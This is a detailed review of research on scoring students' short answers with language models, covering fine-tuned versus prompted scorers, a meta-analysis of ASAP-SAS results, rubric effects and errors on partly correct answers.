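Adding the rubric raised Llama's average from 0.76 to 0.78, with gains on seven items and losses on three. A small gain is expected because a model given more than 1,000 scored answers to a question can infer most of the rules from the scores. The rubric should matter more for a new question, because the written rules are then the model's main guide.

An ordinary fine-tuned classifier cannot make full use of those rules. Its output layer has a fixed set of scores, so a model built for items worth 0 to 2 cannot score one worth 0 to 3. One solution is to pair the answer with each rubric level and ask which pair fits best, but then the model has to process the answer three or four times.

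*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUSPAN, a method that puts all the scoring material into a single input. For the glass of water, the input would contain the question, a sample solution, the student's answer, the text of the three rubric levels and a scoring instruction, in that order. A decoder computes a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, which reflects that word and everything before it. RUSPAN takes the list at the end of each rubric level, which therefore reflects both the rule and the student's answer.

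In most versions, the method combines each list with the one at the end of the whole input. A small scoring network, the same for every level, then turns the result into a single value s. The values become probabilities by this formula:

P(level k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sum covers all levels in the rubric, and the level with the highest probability becomes the score. The number of levels can vary between items because the network evaluates one level at a time.

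The next table shows macro-F1 results on ASAP-SAS, on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for each score level. Rare scores count as much as common ones, and a two-point error counts no more than a one-point error. The figures are therefore not comparable with the QWK values of Kim and colleagues.

| Fine-tuned model | RUSPAN (best of four versions) | Answer paired with each level | Model writes the score as text |
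|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 77.8 | 74.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 80.7 | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 80.8 | not tested | 73.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 79.4 | not tested | 74.6 |

All of these models were trained on scored answers to the same ten items. The last column shows that how a model gives its score can matter a great deal, particularly for a small model. The same 1-billion-parameter Llama was more than 20 points better when it chose among rubric levels than when it wrote out a score. RUSPAN's lead over the pairing method is smaller, and it is slightly overstated because the best of four versions was chosen by test results.

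On other data sets, the older methods were sometimes as good or better. RUSPAN's best results on SciEntsBank, with answers divided into correct, partially correct and incorrect, were 76.2 on new questions and 74.1 on new areas of science. SciEntsBank has no rubrics, so Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write them. But on German science questions that the models had not seen in training, replacing the teachers' rubrics with generated ones usually lowered the scores.

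A harder test is to apply a trained scorer to a different data set without further training. Sun and colleagues trained models on three English sets together, then tested them on answers in German and Portuguese. The best version of the largest Llama reached 56.7 on the German set and 48.2 on the Portuguese one, compared with 69.6 and 69.9 when that model was trained on those sets.

Part of the difficulty arose because a decoder processes text in order. Its representation of the third rubric level also reflects the first two, so the model adapts to the pattern of the rubrics in its training data. Sun and colleagues blocked the levels from influencing one another and numbered the word positions in each level as if it came directly after the answer. This raised results on the Portuguese set by 6.9 to 12.5 points, but they remained far below those of models trained on Portuguese answers.

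### Prompted models on SciEntsBank

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, used prompts alone to score 996 answers from SciEntsBank. They had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen (Alibaba's Qwen) score every answer three times. Each model rated five aspects of the answer from 0 to 4: whether it contained the necessary concepts, related them correctly, gave enough reasoning, avoided contradicting the reference answer and stayed on the subject. The answer's score was the average of the five ratings, and a score of 3 or more counted as correct.

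The scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well. When a correct and an incorrect answer were paired at random, GPT gave the correct one the higher score about 91 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 90 per cent for DeepSeek and 87 per cent for Qianwen. Zhao and Li compared these results with simple measures of the text. The figure was 59 per cent for answer length, 74 per cent for the proportion of words shared with the reference answer, and 76 per cent for a statistical model that combined several such measures. The prompted models' scores therefore reflected much more than length and vocabulary.

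They did less well at deciding whether a particular answer was correct. GPT matched the official label on 84.5 per cent of answers, but only about a quarter of the answers were correct, so a program that rejected every answer would have matched 75 per cent. GPT's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.59. GPT accepted 77 incorrect answers and rejected 77 of the 250 correct ones.

Qianwen rejected half of the correct answers, mainly because it scored strictly. Lowering its pass mark from 3 to 2.5 raised the share of correct answers it accepted to 79 per cent, but it also accepted more incorrect ones. A prompted model can therefore rank answers well and still need some human-scored answers to set the boundary between scores.

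On the scale of 0 to 4, averaged over all models and runs, correct answers scored 3.08, partially correct ones 2.48, irrelevant ones 1.57, contradictory ones 1.27 and those without subject content 0.72. Overall consistency between runs was high, but the score for an individual answer often changed. Two GPT runs gave an answer exactly the same average 36 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for DeepSeek. The typical change was small, at 0.24 points for GPT.

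The combined score of all three models was no better than GPT's alone at separating correct from incorrect answers, and all three were wrong about the same 89 answers. Zhao and Li did not test a plain prompt that asked for a single overall score, so it is unclear whether rating five separate aspects helped.

### Earlier results

Before prompting became common, researchers mainly tried to improve fine-tuned encoders. In 2022, for example, Christopher Ormerod worked on scoring short answers with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several pretrained models. Sun and colleagues group this work with systems that have a fixed set of scores, which do well on a familiar data set but cannot be used directly on one with a different scoring scale.

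The first large studies of prompting gave discouraging results. In 2024, Chamieh and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama on existing data sets. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found low performance and concluded that there was "no basis for applying LLMs for short-answer scoring", especially where a question required subject knowledge or complex reasoning. Fine-tuning improved the results. *S-GRADES* (2026) notes that Jiang and Bosch compared prompting methods on ASAP-SAS, also in 2024.

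Latif and Zhai, also in 2024, got better results from a GPT model by fine-tuning GPT-3.5. In a science assessment, it performed 9.1 per cent better on average than a scorer based on BERT. Both scorers were supervised, so this does not contradict the poor results for prompting. It suggests that a larger model can make better use of the same kind of training, although Llama's advantage over BERT on ASAP-SAS was much smaller.

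A year later, Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, reported much better results from prompting alone. They tested off-the-shelf models on high school mathematics and English questions, with answers marked correct or incorrect. Several models predicted the human scores almost perfectly on many, but not all, of the items. According to Baumartz and colleagues, the study covered 11 models, which agreed with one another more than the human raters did.

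Baumartz and colleagues' own experiment was also favourable. They tested 15 open-weight models on 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, which raters had scored on 103 criteria. For 91 of these criteria, replacing one rater with the best combination of model and prompt kept agreement within the group at least as high as before. However, the researchers tried 523 prompt configurations, so the best results may be partly due to luck. A testing programme would have to choose its prompt before seeing the new scores.

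### Why the results conflict

Differences in the models and measures explain some of the disagreement, but much of it comes from how many scored answers the model has learned from, how detailed the rubric is, and what the item asks for.

The effect of training on scored answers is clearest in ALICE, a German data set of 16,572 answers to 112 science and mathematics questions. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (*ALICE*, 2026) kept 22 questions out of training so that they could test fine-tuned models both on new answers to familiar questions and on unseen questions. On familiar questions, the best fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 76.7 in judging how well students had answered. On unseen questions, the best result fell to 69.5, while GPT-5-mini reached 66.1 without fine-tuning.

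The fine-tuned models' lead was only 3.4 points when they could not learn from answers to the question itself. When the same researchers had models judge how well students used particular scientific concepts, the lead on new questions nearly disappeared (60.0 compared with 59.9). Kim and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only on familiar items, where training helps most. That is a fair test for a programme that uses the same items for years and has already paid raters to score thousands of answers, but the results on new questions are more relevant to a teacher who has just written a question.

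The ALICE experiments also show the value of a detailed rubric. GPT-5-mini scored 43.3 on the new questions when the prompt gave only the names of the levels, such as "partially correct", and 64.0 when the prompt described each level. The largest open-weight Llama model in the study, with 70 billion parameters, improved from 42.0 to 60.6, but an 8-billion-parameter version barely changed, apparently because it could not apply the rubric.

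In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), Frohn and colleagues likewise found that a more detailed, structured rubric improved agreement for every model tested. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.886, compared with 0.948 between human raters. The answers concerned computer commands, so the kappa is weak evidence about school science, but the effect of the rubric was similar.

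*RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses software to improve the rubric without changing the scoring model. The program looks for mistakes in the model's scores and proposes small changes to the rules, such as stricter requirements for 3 points. It then tests promising changes on other scored answers and accepts only those that correct enough errors without introducing many new ones. On five private short-answer items, GPT-5-mini had a QWK of 0.73 with the original rubric and 0.81 with the revised one. It reached 0.83 with GradeOpt, an earlier program that also rewrites scoring guidelines based on mistakes.

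Both programs rely on human-scored answers to find the mistakes. The model is still a prompted scorer, but the revised rubric contains some of the information that fine-tuning would otherwise put into the model's weights. A teacher can read and reject a revised rubric, unlike the weights of a fine-tuned model.

The ASAP-SAS results in *RubricWorld* are harder to interpret. With the original rubric, GPT-5-mini matched the human score on only 7.8 per cent of answers to item 1. Random guessing among the item's four possible scores would match 25 per cent. Kim and colleagues obtained a QWK of 0.69 on the same item with the older GPT-4.1, so the low figure probably reflects a problem in the set-up and should not count as evidence of how well the model scores.

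Agreement varies widely between items, even with the same model and a similar prompt. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1's agreement with human raters ranged from 0.76 on item 9 to 0.34 on item 7, the question about Rose, where a supporting detail earns a point only if the character trait is acceptable. A fine-tuned model can learn from 1,432 scored answers which traits the raters accepted, whereas GPT-4.1 had only the rubric and 30 examples. The fine-tuned models still reached only about 0.7 on this item, far below the 0.96 agreement between human raters.

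Factual items seem to be easier for models to score. According to a summary by Baumartz and colleagues, Emirtekin and Özarslan compared four prompted models with human raters on university students' short answers. Agreement was higher on criteria about facts and definitions than on those that required inference or attention to context. A test's average agreement therefore depends on its mix of questions, and results can be near-perfect in a study of factual items marked correct or incorrect even though they are not on ASAP-SAS.

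The newest models named in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, which *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* tests on biology answers. Zhao and Li do not say which versions they used. The figures describe older models and do not show what those released in the second half of 2026 can do. The difference of 0.15 between GPT-4.1 and Llama with the rubric, for example, comes from one way of prompting a model released in April 2025.

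## Pooled results: a meta-analysis of 890 scores on ten items

When two scoring experiments disagree, it is hard to tell whether the models, the prompts or the items caused the difference. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and estimates the effect of each factor. Hardy published one for ASAP-SAS in March 2026, covering 890 QWK values, each measuring how closely one scorer agreed with human raters on one of the ten items.

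The abstract reports that decoders fall short of encoders by 0.37, but the difference in QWK is smaller. Much of that difference probably comes from prompting rather than the design of the models.

### The eight studies

Hardy searched five research databases for papers that mention ASAP-SAS and found 205. Of these, 92 used pretrained language models, and 75 of the 92 tested one on the data set. A study qualified if it reported QWK for all ten items or published enough data for Hardy to calculate it. Sixty-five of the 75 did neither. Hardy also left out ensembles, whose member models' contributions nobody could separate, and figures that one paper had copied from another. The counts for the last steps of the search are slightly inconsistent, but the final list has eight studies, and their score counts do sum to 890.

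Three of the eight studies, by Surya and colleagues (2019), Zeng and colleagues (2023) and Todorov and colleagues, fine-tuned only BERT. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (Ormerod and Kwako, 2024) tested four small open-weight decoders before and after fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) contributed the most scores, from prompting six decoders, none newer than 2024.

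| Study | Results | Median QWK | Scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya and colleagues | 10 | 0.72 | Fine-tuned BERT |
| Ormerod (2022) | 130 | 0.76 | Fine-tuned encoders |
| Zeng and colleagues | 120 | 0.69 | Fine-tuned BERT |
| Jiang and Bosch | 60 | 0.63 | Prompted GPT-4 |
| Ormerod and Kwako | 80 | 0.61 | Decoders, half prompted and half fine-tuned |
| Kim and colleagues | 90 | 0.72 | Fine-tuned encoders and decoders, prompted decoders |
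| Todorov and colleagues | 40 | 0.74 | Fine-tuned BERT |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 360 | 0.45 | Prompted decoders |

In Sivakumar and colleagues' results for item 3, the answers seemed to be matched with the wrong scores, and Hardy could not reproduce the results with the same prompts. Hardy reports removing them, but the total of 360 results seems to include them, because it works out to 60 per model, which is six for each of ten items and does not divide evenly among nine.

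### How the analysis combines the results

QWK cannot rise above 1, so an improvement near the top of the scale is harder to achieve than one of the same size in the middle. Hardy therefore converts each value with the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale towards its ends:

z = ½ ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK))

A rise in QWK from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.14 to z, while a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.58.

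A statistical model then predicts z from whether the item tests reading or science, whether the scorer is a decoder, how large the scorer is, how it splits words into pieces, and how well human raters agreed on the item. An ordinary regression would not be enough because the 890 results are not independent. For example, Ormerod and Kwako's 80 results come from four language models, and one mistake in their set-up could have lowered dozens of results at once.

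Hardy handles this with a mixed-effects model. Besides the effects of the listed characteristics, the model includes a deviation from the average for each study, language model, training method and item. Hardy assumes that these deviations scatter around zero. In the most elaborate version, the deviations for each study, language model and training method can differ from item to item, since a scorer may do well on item 5 and badly on item 7. Hardy estimated this version with both conventional methods and Bayesian ones, which tend to be more stable when there are few studies.

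In the Bayesian estimate, the listed characteristics explain about 24 per cent of the variation in z, and adding the deviations raises this to about 88 per cent. For several items, the differences between studies and between training methods were larger than the differences between language models. The way researchers set up a scorer therefore seems to matter at least as much as their choice of model.

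### Reading items and science items

Automated scorers agreed less with human raters on the five reading items than on the five science items, with an estimated effect of −0.21 on the z scale. For an encoder like BERT, the analysis predicts a QWK of about 0.77 on a science item and about 0.67 on a reading item, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.56 to 0.76 for the reading item.

This is the most stable result in the meta-analysis. Hardy fitted 16 versions of the model, nine of them to a reduced set of data. The estimate stayed between −0.20 and −0.24 in every version, and none of the intervals included zero.

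Hardy's explanation is that reading items depend more on meaning. A science answer often needs particular facts, which have a limited vocabulary, whereas a reading answer may draw any of several acceptable inferences from a story. But the two groups also differ in the length of their scoring scales, which the analysis does not control for. All five reading items are scored from 0 to 2, while four of the five science items are scored from 0 to 3, and QWK tends to be lower on short scales.

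Item 10 is the only science item scored from 0 to 2. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, BERT reached 0.71 on it, compared with 0.80 or 0.81 on the other four science items and an average of 0.72 on the reading items. One item with damaged text is weak evidence that the scale matters, but ten items are too few to separate the effect of the scale from that of the subject. High agreement is still possible on a short scale, since human raters agree almost perfectly on item 7, which is also scored from 0 to 2.

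### Character traits and passing moods

Item 7 asks students to read an 876-word story, name one trait of Rose based on her conversations with Anna or Aunt Kolab, and support it with one detail. Human raters reached a QWK of 0.97. The best ensemble of fine-tuned models reached 0.73, and prompted GPT-4 reached 0.50.

When Hardy repeated some of the experiments on a small scale, the models often accepted "frustrated", "helping" or "caring for her sister" as character traits. These answers describe an emotion or action in one scene, whereas a trait lasts beyond that scene. Human raters had little trouble making this distinction.

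Under this rubric, this mistake can produce a two-point error. A student who writes that Rose is frustrated and supports it with a well-chosen detail should get 0, because the detail earns nothing without an acceptable trait. A model that accepts the trait will give 2 points. QWK penalises two-point errors heavily, so a single misunderstanding can lower it substantially.

Hardy tried giving the models more detailed instructions on this point, providing the full story, and prompting them to reason. None of these changed much, but Hardy calls the trials anecdotal and gives no figures.

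The item also illustrates a broader finding that agreement between human raters did not predict how well language models would score an item. The estimated effect was 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Hardy concludes that developers should not expect an item to be easy for a model because it is easy for people, and item 7 is enough to support that advice. But the interval is wide because ten items provide only ten figures for human agreement, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Higgins and colleagues doubt the human figures, and inflated figures on some items could also hide a real relationship.

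### How large the decoder gap is

In the text, Hardy puts the decoder effect at −0.39 on the z scale, while the abstract and the results table give 0.37. The two figures are consistent because the table reverses the Fisher transformation for each coefficient, and tanh(0.39) is 0.37. This conversion works for a single QWK value, but not for a difference between two QWK values. It gives the right drop only for an encoder whose QWK is 0, which would fall to −0.37.

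For an encoder with a QWK of 0.77, the calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the encoder's QWK to z: ½ ln(1.77 / 0.23) = 1.02.
2. Subtract the decoder effect: 1.02 − 0.39 = 0.63.
3. Convert the result back to QWK: (e^1.26 − 1) / (e^1.26 + 1) = 0.56.

The predicted gap is therefore 0.21, not 0.37. A fall from 0.77 to 0.56 is still serious, because it takes a scorer from above the usual 0.70 threshold to well below it. But the interval around 0.56 runs from 0.34 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe loss to a modest one.

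All seven versions of the analysis in Hardy's main table put decoders below encoders, but in four of them the interval includes zero. According to Hardy's description, these are the four conventional versions that account separately for the training method. The headline figure comes from the Bayesian estimate of the most elaborate version. Under the conventional estimate of that version, a QWK of 0.77 would fall only to about 0.71, and the interval includes zero.

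Hardy also repeated the analysis without the studies by Sivakumar and colleagues and by Todorov and colleagues, which both contained suspect results. Decoders were again lower in all nine versions, but eight of the nine intervals included zero.

Model size had a small positive effect of 0.06 in the full data, but the effect was zero or slightly negative without the two studies. If Hardy measured size in powers of ten, as the summary of the studies suggests, an effect of 0.06 means that a model ten times as large would go from 0.77 to about 0.79.

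Agreement tended to be best when a model's vocabulary, the set of words and word pieces into which it divides text, was medium-sized. Hardy suggests that a small vocabulary breaks children's misspellings into too many fragments, while a very large one contains pieces that rarely appeared in the model's training data. But developers tend to use similar vocabularies within a family of models, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between families.

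In the paper's limitations section, Hardy advises readers to consider "only the direction" of the estimates and not their magnitude. That advice is a better guide than the abstract's description of 0.37 as "a substantial difference in agreement with humans".

### Architecture or prompting

Even the direction is hard to interpret, because of how the eight studies used the two kinds of model. These totals come from Hardy's own classification of the results:

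| | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 320 | 0 |
| Decoders | 80 | 490 |

Every encoder was trained on human-scored answers to the item it scored, whereas 86 per cent of the decoder results came from models that had not been fine-tuned. Comparing encoders with decoders therefore largely means comparing fine-tuning with prompting. Sivakumar and colleagues supplied 360 of the 570 decoder results.

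Hardy tries to correct for this by giving each training method its own deviation in the model. But of the four categories of training method, ordinary fine-tuning contains only encoders, and the other three (low-rank adaptation, single prompts and multiple prompts) contain only decoders. Since no encoder and decoder share a training method, the model can separate the effects of architecture and training only by assuming that the deviations scatter around zero. That probably explains why the intervals widen when the analysis allows for training.

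The decoder results are also a mixed group. The 90 results from Kim and colleagues appear to include three versions of their hybrid system, AnalyticScore. Low agreement in those versions may reflect the limits of the system's scoring formula as well as those of the decoder.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Ormerod and Kwako gave each decoder the rubric and the student's answer, recorded its score, and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each item with low-rank adaptation. They also fine-tuned BERT. The table gives the average QWK over the ten items and the QWK for item 7.

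| Model | All items, prompted | All items, fine-tuned | Item 7, prompted | Item 7, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Gemma | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| BERT | – | 0.75 | – | 0.68 |

Fine-tuning raised the decoders' average by about 0.41 without changing their basic design, and all four then matched or slightly outperformed BERT. Kim and colleagues likewise found fine-tuned Llama and BERT within 0.03 of each other. On item 7, Hardy's main example of what language models cannot do, all four fine-tuned decoders outperformed BERT but remained far below the human raters.

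The prompted scores in this table are probably too low. Ormerod and Kwako allowed each model to produce only one word or word piece and recorded a score of 0 if it was not a number, so a student received 0 points if the model began its reply with "The". These results, which are included in the 890, therefore reflect how well the models followed the required format as well as how well they scored answers.

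### Whether next-word training is to blame

Hardy attributes the decoder gap to how the models are trained. Decoders learn to predict the next word, which rewards fluent continuations and familiar patterns, while encoders learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Hardy argues that the encoder's training is better suited to scoring, which may require connecting ideas from different parts of an answer. The abstract leaves open another explanation, that researchers used the decoders badly.

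If next-word training made it harder to judge meaning, performance should drop more for decoders than for encoders from science items to reading items. Hardy tested this in the reduced data and found no difference. The estimates were 0.01 or zero, with narrow intervals. Reading items were harder for both kinds of model, by about the same amount.

Experiments outside education have compared the two kinds of training directly. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, built pairs of encoders and decoders with the same data, size and training recipe. The two models in each pair differed only in what they learned to predict and whether they could use later words in the text. In one test, MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking an answer for a required idea. With 400 million parameters, the encoder was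 right 91.3 per cent of the time and the decoder 88.2 per cent. An encoder with 150 million parameters also beat that decoder, scoring 89.2 per cent. Training the decoders for a while longer to predict hidden words did not close the gap.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models and also found that learning to predict hidden words usually produced better classifiers. But next-word training gave better results early on, and its models were less sensitive to fine-tuning settings. With the same amount of computing, switching from next-word to hidden-word prediction partway through training worked better than using hidden words throughout. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-word training steers a model away from meaning.

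So encoders do seem to classify better than decoders of equal size, but only by a few percentage points. That cannot account for a fall in QWK from 0.77 to 0.56, though it may help explain why BERT keeps up with decoders some 70 times its size on ASAP-SAS. The number of scored answers probably matters too. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025) compares an encoder with a decoder on a different task, classifying how two passages of text relate to each other, across 38 collections of text. It suggests that the encoder can do just as well when it has enough labelled examples, and ASAP-SAS has more than 1,000 for each item.

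For a testing programme with that many scored answers, the choice between the two may depend on computing time. Ormerod and Kwako's decoders took 7 to 12 times as long to train as BERT, and 18 to 38 times as long to score the test answers. A teacher with no scored answers cannot fine-tune either kind. The meta-analysis is of little use to that teacher, because its prompted results come from models no newer than GPT-4.1.

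### Results that studies leave out

Hardy is more troubled by the 65 studies that did not qualify than by anything in the eight that did. Some reported accuracy instead of QWK. Others invented their own measures, gave only averages or tested only some of the items. Hardy says that no study reporting only some items chose those on which more complete studies found low scores, and concludes that researchers are hiding bad results.

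The pattern is suspicious, but it is not proof. Hardy chose not to name the excluded studies and does not count how often they omitted each item, so readers cannot check the claim. Some researchers may have had ordinary reasons for their choices. A team interested in science education, for example, does not need the story about Rose. Sun and colleagues used macro-F1 for RUSPAN because they were comparing classifiers across several data sets, some of which have labels instead of scores. Essay research also uses inconsistent measures. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of studies that used language models, found that QWK was the most common measure but that many studies reported correlations.

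Hardy also suggests that the missing items are the ones that expose the weaknesses of next-word training. The analysis does not support this, since reading items lowered encoders' scores just as much.

Requiring all ten items keeps out studies that dropped the hard ones, but it can't correct for experiments that researchers never published. If poor results from prompting usually go unpublished, the true average for prompted models is even lower than the pooled one. On the other hand, Hardy excluded ensembles, which leaves out some of the best systems. One of Ormerod's ensembles from 2022 averaged 0.80, higher than any single model in the table above. Studies can report every item, as Sun and colleagues did in October 2026 when they gave QWK for each question in a test on ASAP-SAS of a scoring method they call a rubric-retrieval framework.

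Even a complete set of published figures can mislead. AutoSAS, an older system built on readable, hand-made features, has an average QWK of 0.79 in Ormerod and Kwako's table, which uses the figure from the AutoSAS developers' paper. When Kim and colleagues ran AutoSAS themselves, it averaged 0.56. Different test answers or settings may explain part of this difference, which is larger than the corrected gap between encoders and decoders. At 0.79, AutoSAS would beat every fine-tuned language model in both studies, but at 0.56 it would trail the best of them by 0.22. An estimate of the agreement lost by using an interpretable scorer therefore has to come from scorers that the same researchers ran on the same answers.

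## Errors that an average score hides: partly correct answers, repeated runs and altered text

Agreement statistics condense hundreds of scores into one number, so a scorer can look acceptable while making most of its mistakes on one kind of answer. A good QWK also does not guarantee that an answer would get the same score if it were scored again or if a few words were changed. To check for these problems, researchers sort errors by the quality of the answer, score the same answers several times, or alter an answer and score it again.

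### Partly correct answers

In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues examined high school students' Hebrew answers to two biology questions. One asks how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke impairs exercise, and the other why a man with few red blood cells finds exercise difficult. The two explanations have the same structure, so the questions share a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the student mentions a change in energy production. An answer's score is the number of criteria it meets.

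The researchers used answers from 669 students for training and answers from another 152 students, collected two years later, for testing. The expert who developed the questions scored all the test answers, and these scores served as the standard for five other scorers:

- a second expert in biology education;
- a Hebrew version of BERT, fine-tuned separately for each criterion of each question;
- GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each prompted with ten scored examples per criterion and run three times, with the majority verdict counting.

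The error is the number of criteria on which a scorer differed from the first expert. If the expert credited criteria 1 to 5 and a model credited 2 to 6, the error is 2, even though both totals are 5. The table gives the average error for answers at selected score levels.

| Question and expert's score | Second expert | Fine-tuned encoder | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
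| Smoking: 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Smoking: 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.27 |
| Smoking: 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| Smoking: 7 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 2.33 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| Smoking: 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Smoking: average** | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Anaemia: 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| Anaemia: 3 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 4.38 |
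| Anaemia: 5 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Anaemia: 7 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 2.59 | 3.50 |
| Anaemia: 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 2.18 |
| **Anaemia: average** | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 3.86 |

The second expert's average error stayed below one criterion at every score level. Both GPT models were off by an average of more than two criteria on answers that deserved 4 to 7 points, but were almost perfect on complete answers. The encoder's errors were more even, with a worst average of 1.5 criteria, but it did worse than the GPT models on complete answers.

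A uniform error rate could not produce this pattern. Suppose a scorer overlooks a fixed share f of the ideas that are present and wrongly credits a fixed share g of those that are missing. Its expected error on an answer that meets k criteria is then:

expected error = k × f + (10 − k) × g

If each criterion were no harder to judge in partly correct answers than in answers worth 0 or 10 points, the model's error would follow a straight line between its values at those two scores. For GPT-4o on the anaemia question, the line would run from 0.29 to 0 and predict an error of about 0.15 at 5 points, but the actual error was 2.22. The individual criteria must therefore be harder for the model to judge in partly correct answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that such answers require finer judgement about how the rubric applies, whereas very good and very bad ones give clearer signals.

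Claude's errors on the anaemia question, by contrast, do lie close to a straight line, which predicts 3.9 errors at a score of 5 points. At a score of 0 every error is an undeserved credit, so Claude credited an average of between five and six ideas to answers that contained none. This general failure is odd because Claude was the best of the prompted scorers on the very similar smoking question. The prompts may be the cause, since Ariely and colleagues wrote them for GPT-4o and nobody adapted them for the other models. The anaemia result is therefore weak evidence about what Claude can do. The same is true for GPT-5.2, which did no better than its predecessor.

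The amount of training material mattered most for answers in the middle of the scale. With two examples per criterion, GPT-4o was off by three criteria or more on answers worth 4 to 6 points, but it made few errors on complete answers. Six examples worked about as well as ten. The encoder was trained on several hundred answers to each question, and its advantage over the GPT models came largely from partly correct answers.

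The study covers only two closely related questions, with 152 test answers to each. Each score level contains an average of about 14 answers per question, so single figures in the table are uncertain. The overall pattern is more reliable, since all but one of the 48 averages across six GPT set-ups, two questions and the four levels from 4 to 7 exceeded two criteria. The second expert is also a high standard for comparison, because the two experts had already practised using the rubric together.

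A larger gap is that the direction of the errors is not reported. Some errors cancel out in the total, and it is unclear whether students in the middle gain or lose marks overall. A 2024 study by Chang and Ginter, cited by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, suggests that they may gain, because it found GPT-4 too lenient with short answers from Finnish university courses. Even when errors cancel out in the total, the feedback would be wrong, because a student would be told to add an idea that is already there and would not be told about the one that is missing.

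### Which answers are hard to score

Cong and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They did not sort answers by their human score but used the models' own mistakes to estimate how hard each answer is to grade. Their method comes from item response theory, which test developers normally use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. Here the language models take the place of the students, and each student answer takes the place of a question:

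P(model i labels answer j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ + uᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

θ is the model's grading ability, b is the difficulty of the answer, and u allows for a model being unusually good or bad on one question. If u is 0, a model with an ability of 0.8 has a 69 per cent chance of labelling an answer of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 23 per cent chance with an answer of difficulty 2.

The 17 open-weight models, which had between 0.8 and 14 billion parameters, each chose one of the five labels for answers from SciEntsBank and Beetle. The highest accuracy was 55 per cent on SciEntsBank and 58 per cent on Beetle, achieved by different models, so none was close to usable as a grader on this task.

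On the hardest fifth of the SciEntsBank answers, accuracy fell to 17 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and 4 per cent for Qwen3.5 (9 billion). Some fall is inevitable, because an answer counts as hard when these same models get it wrong, so the difference between models is more informative. Gemma led Qwen by only 4 percentage points over all answers but was four times as accurate on the hardest ones. Models whose accuracy fell steeply on one data set tended to show a steep fall on the other.

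On hard answers, the models tended to label correct and incorrect answers alike "partially correct", and they often labelled partially correct answers "correct". A partial-credit label from such a model may therefore mean only that the answer was unclear. Larger models can make similar mistakes. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, ran a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters on SciEntsBank and found that it most often confused "partially correct" with "correct". It also gave partial credit to many irrelevant answers. Its accuracy fell from 76 per cent with two labels to 57 per cent with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

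The answers that were hard for Cong and colleagues' models to score tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer and less like other students' answers. Answer length was almost unrelated to difficulty. Even the strongest correlation was only about 0.30, which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation, so a program could not reliably pick out hard answers from any one of these properties.

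It is also uncertain whether human graders and models struggle with the same questions. Hardy found no link on the ten ASAP-SAS items. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, found a strong link among 12 medical school questions. Four of the five questions on which three human graders agreed least were also among the worst for the two best models. Both results rest on few questions.

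### Sending uncertain answers to people

Based on the pattern they found, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose that a prompted model score every answer and that a person rescore those the model did not score very high or very low. Once there were enough human-scored answers, the programme could use them to fine-tune a model and automate more of the scoring.

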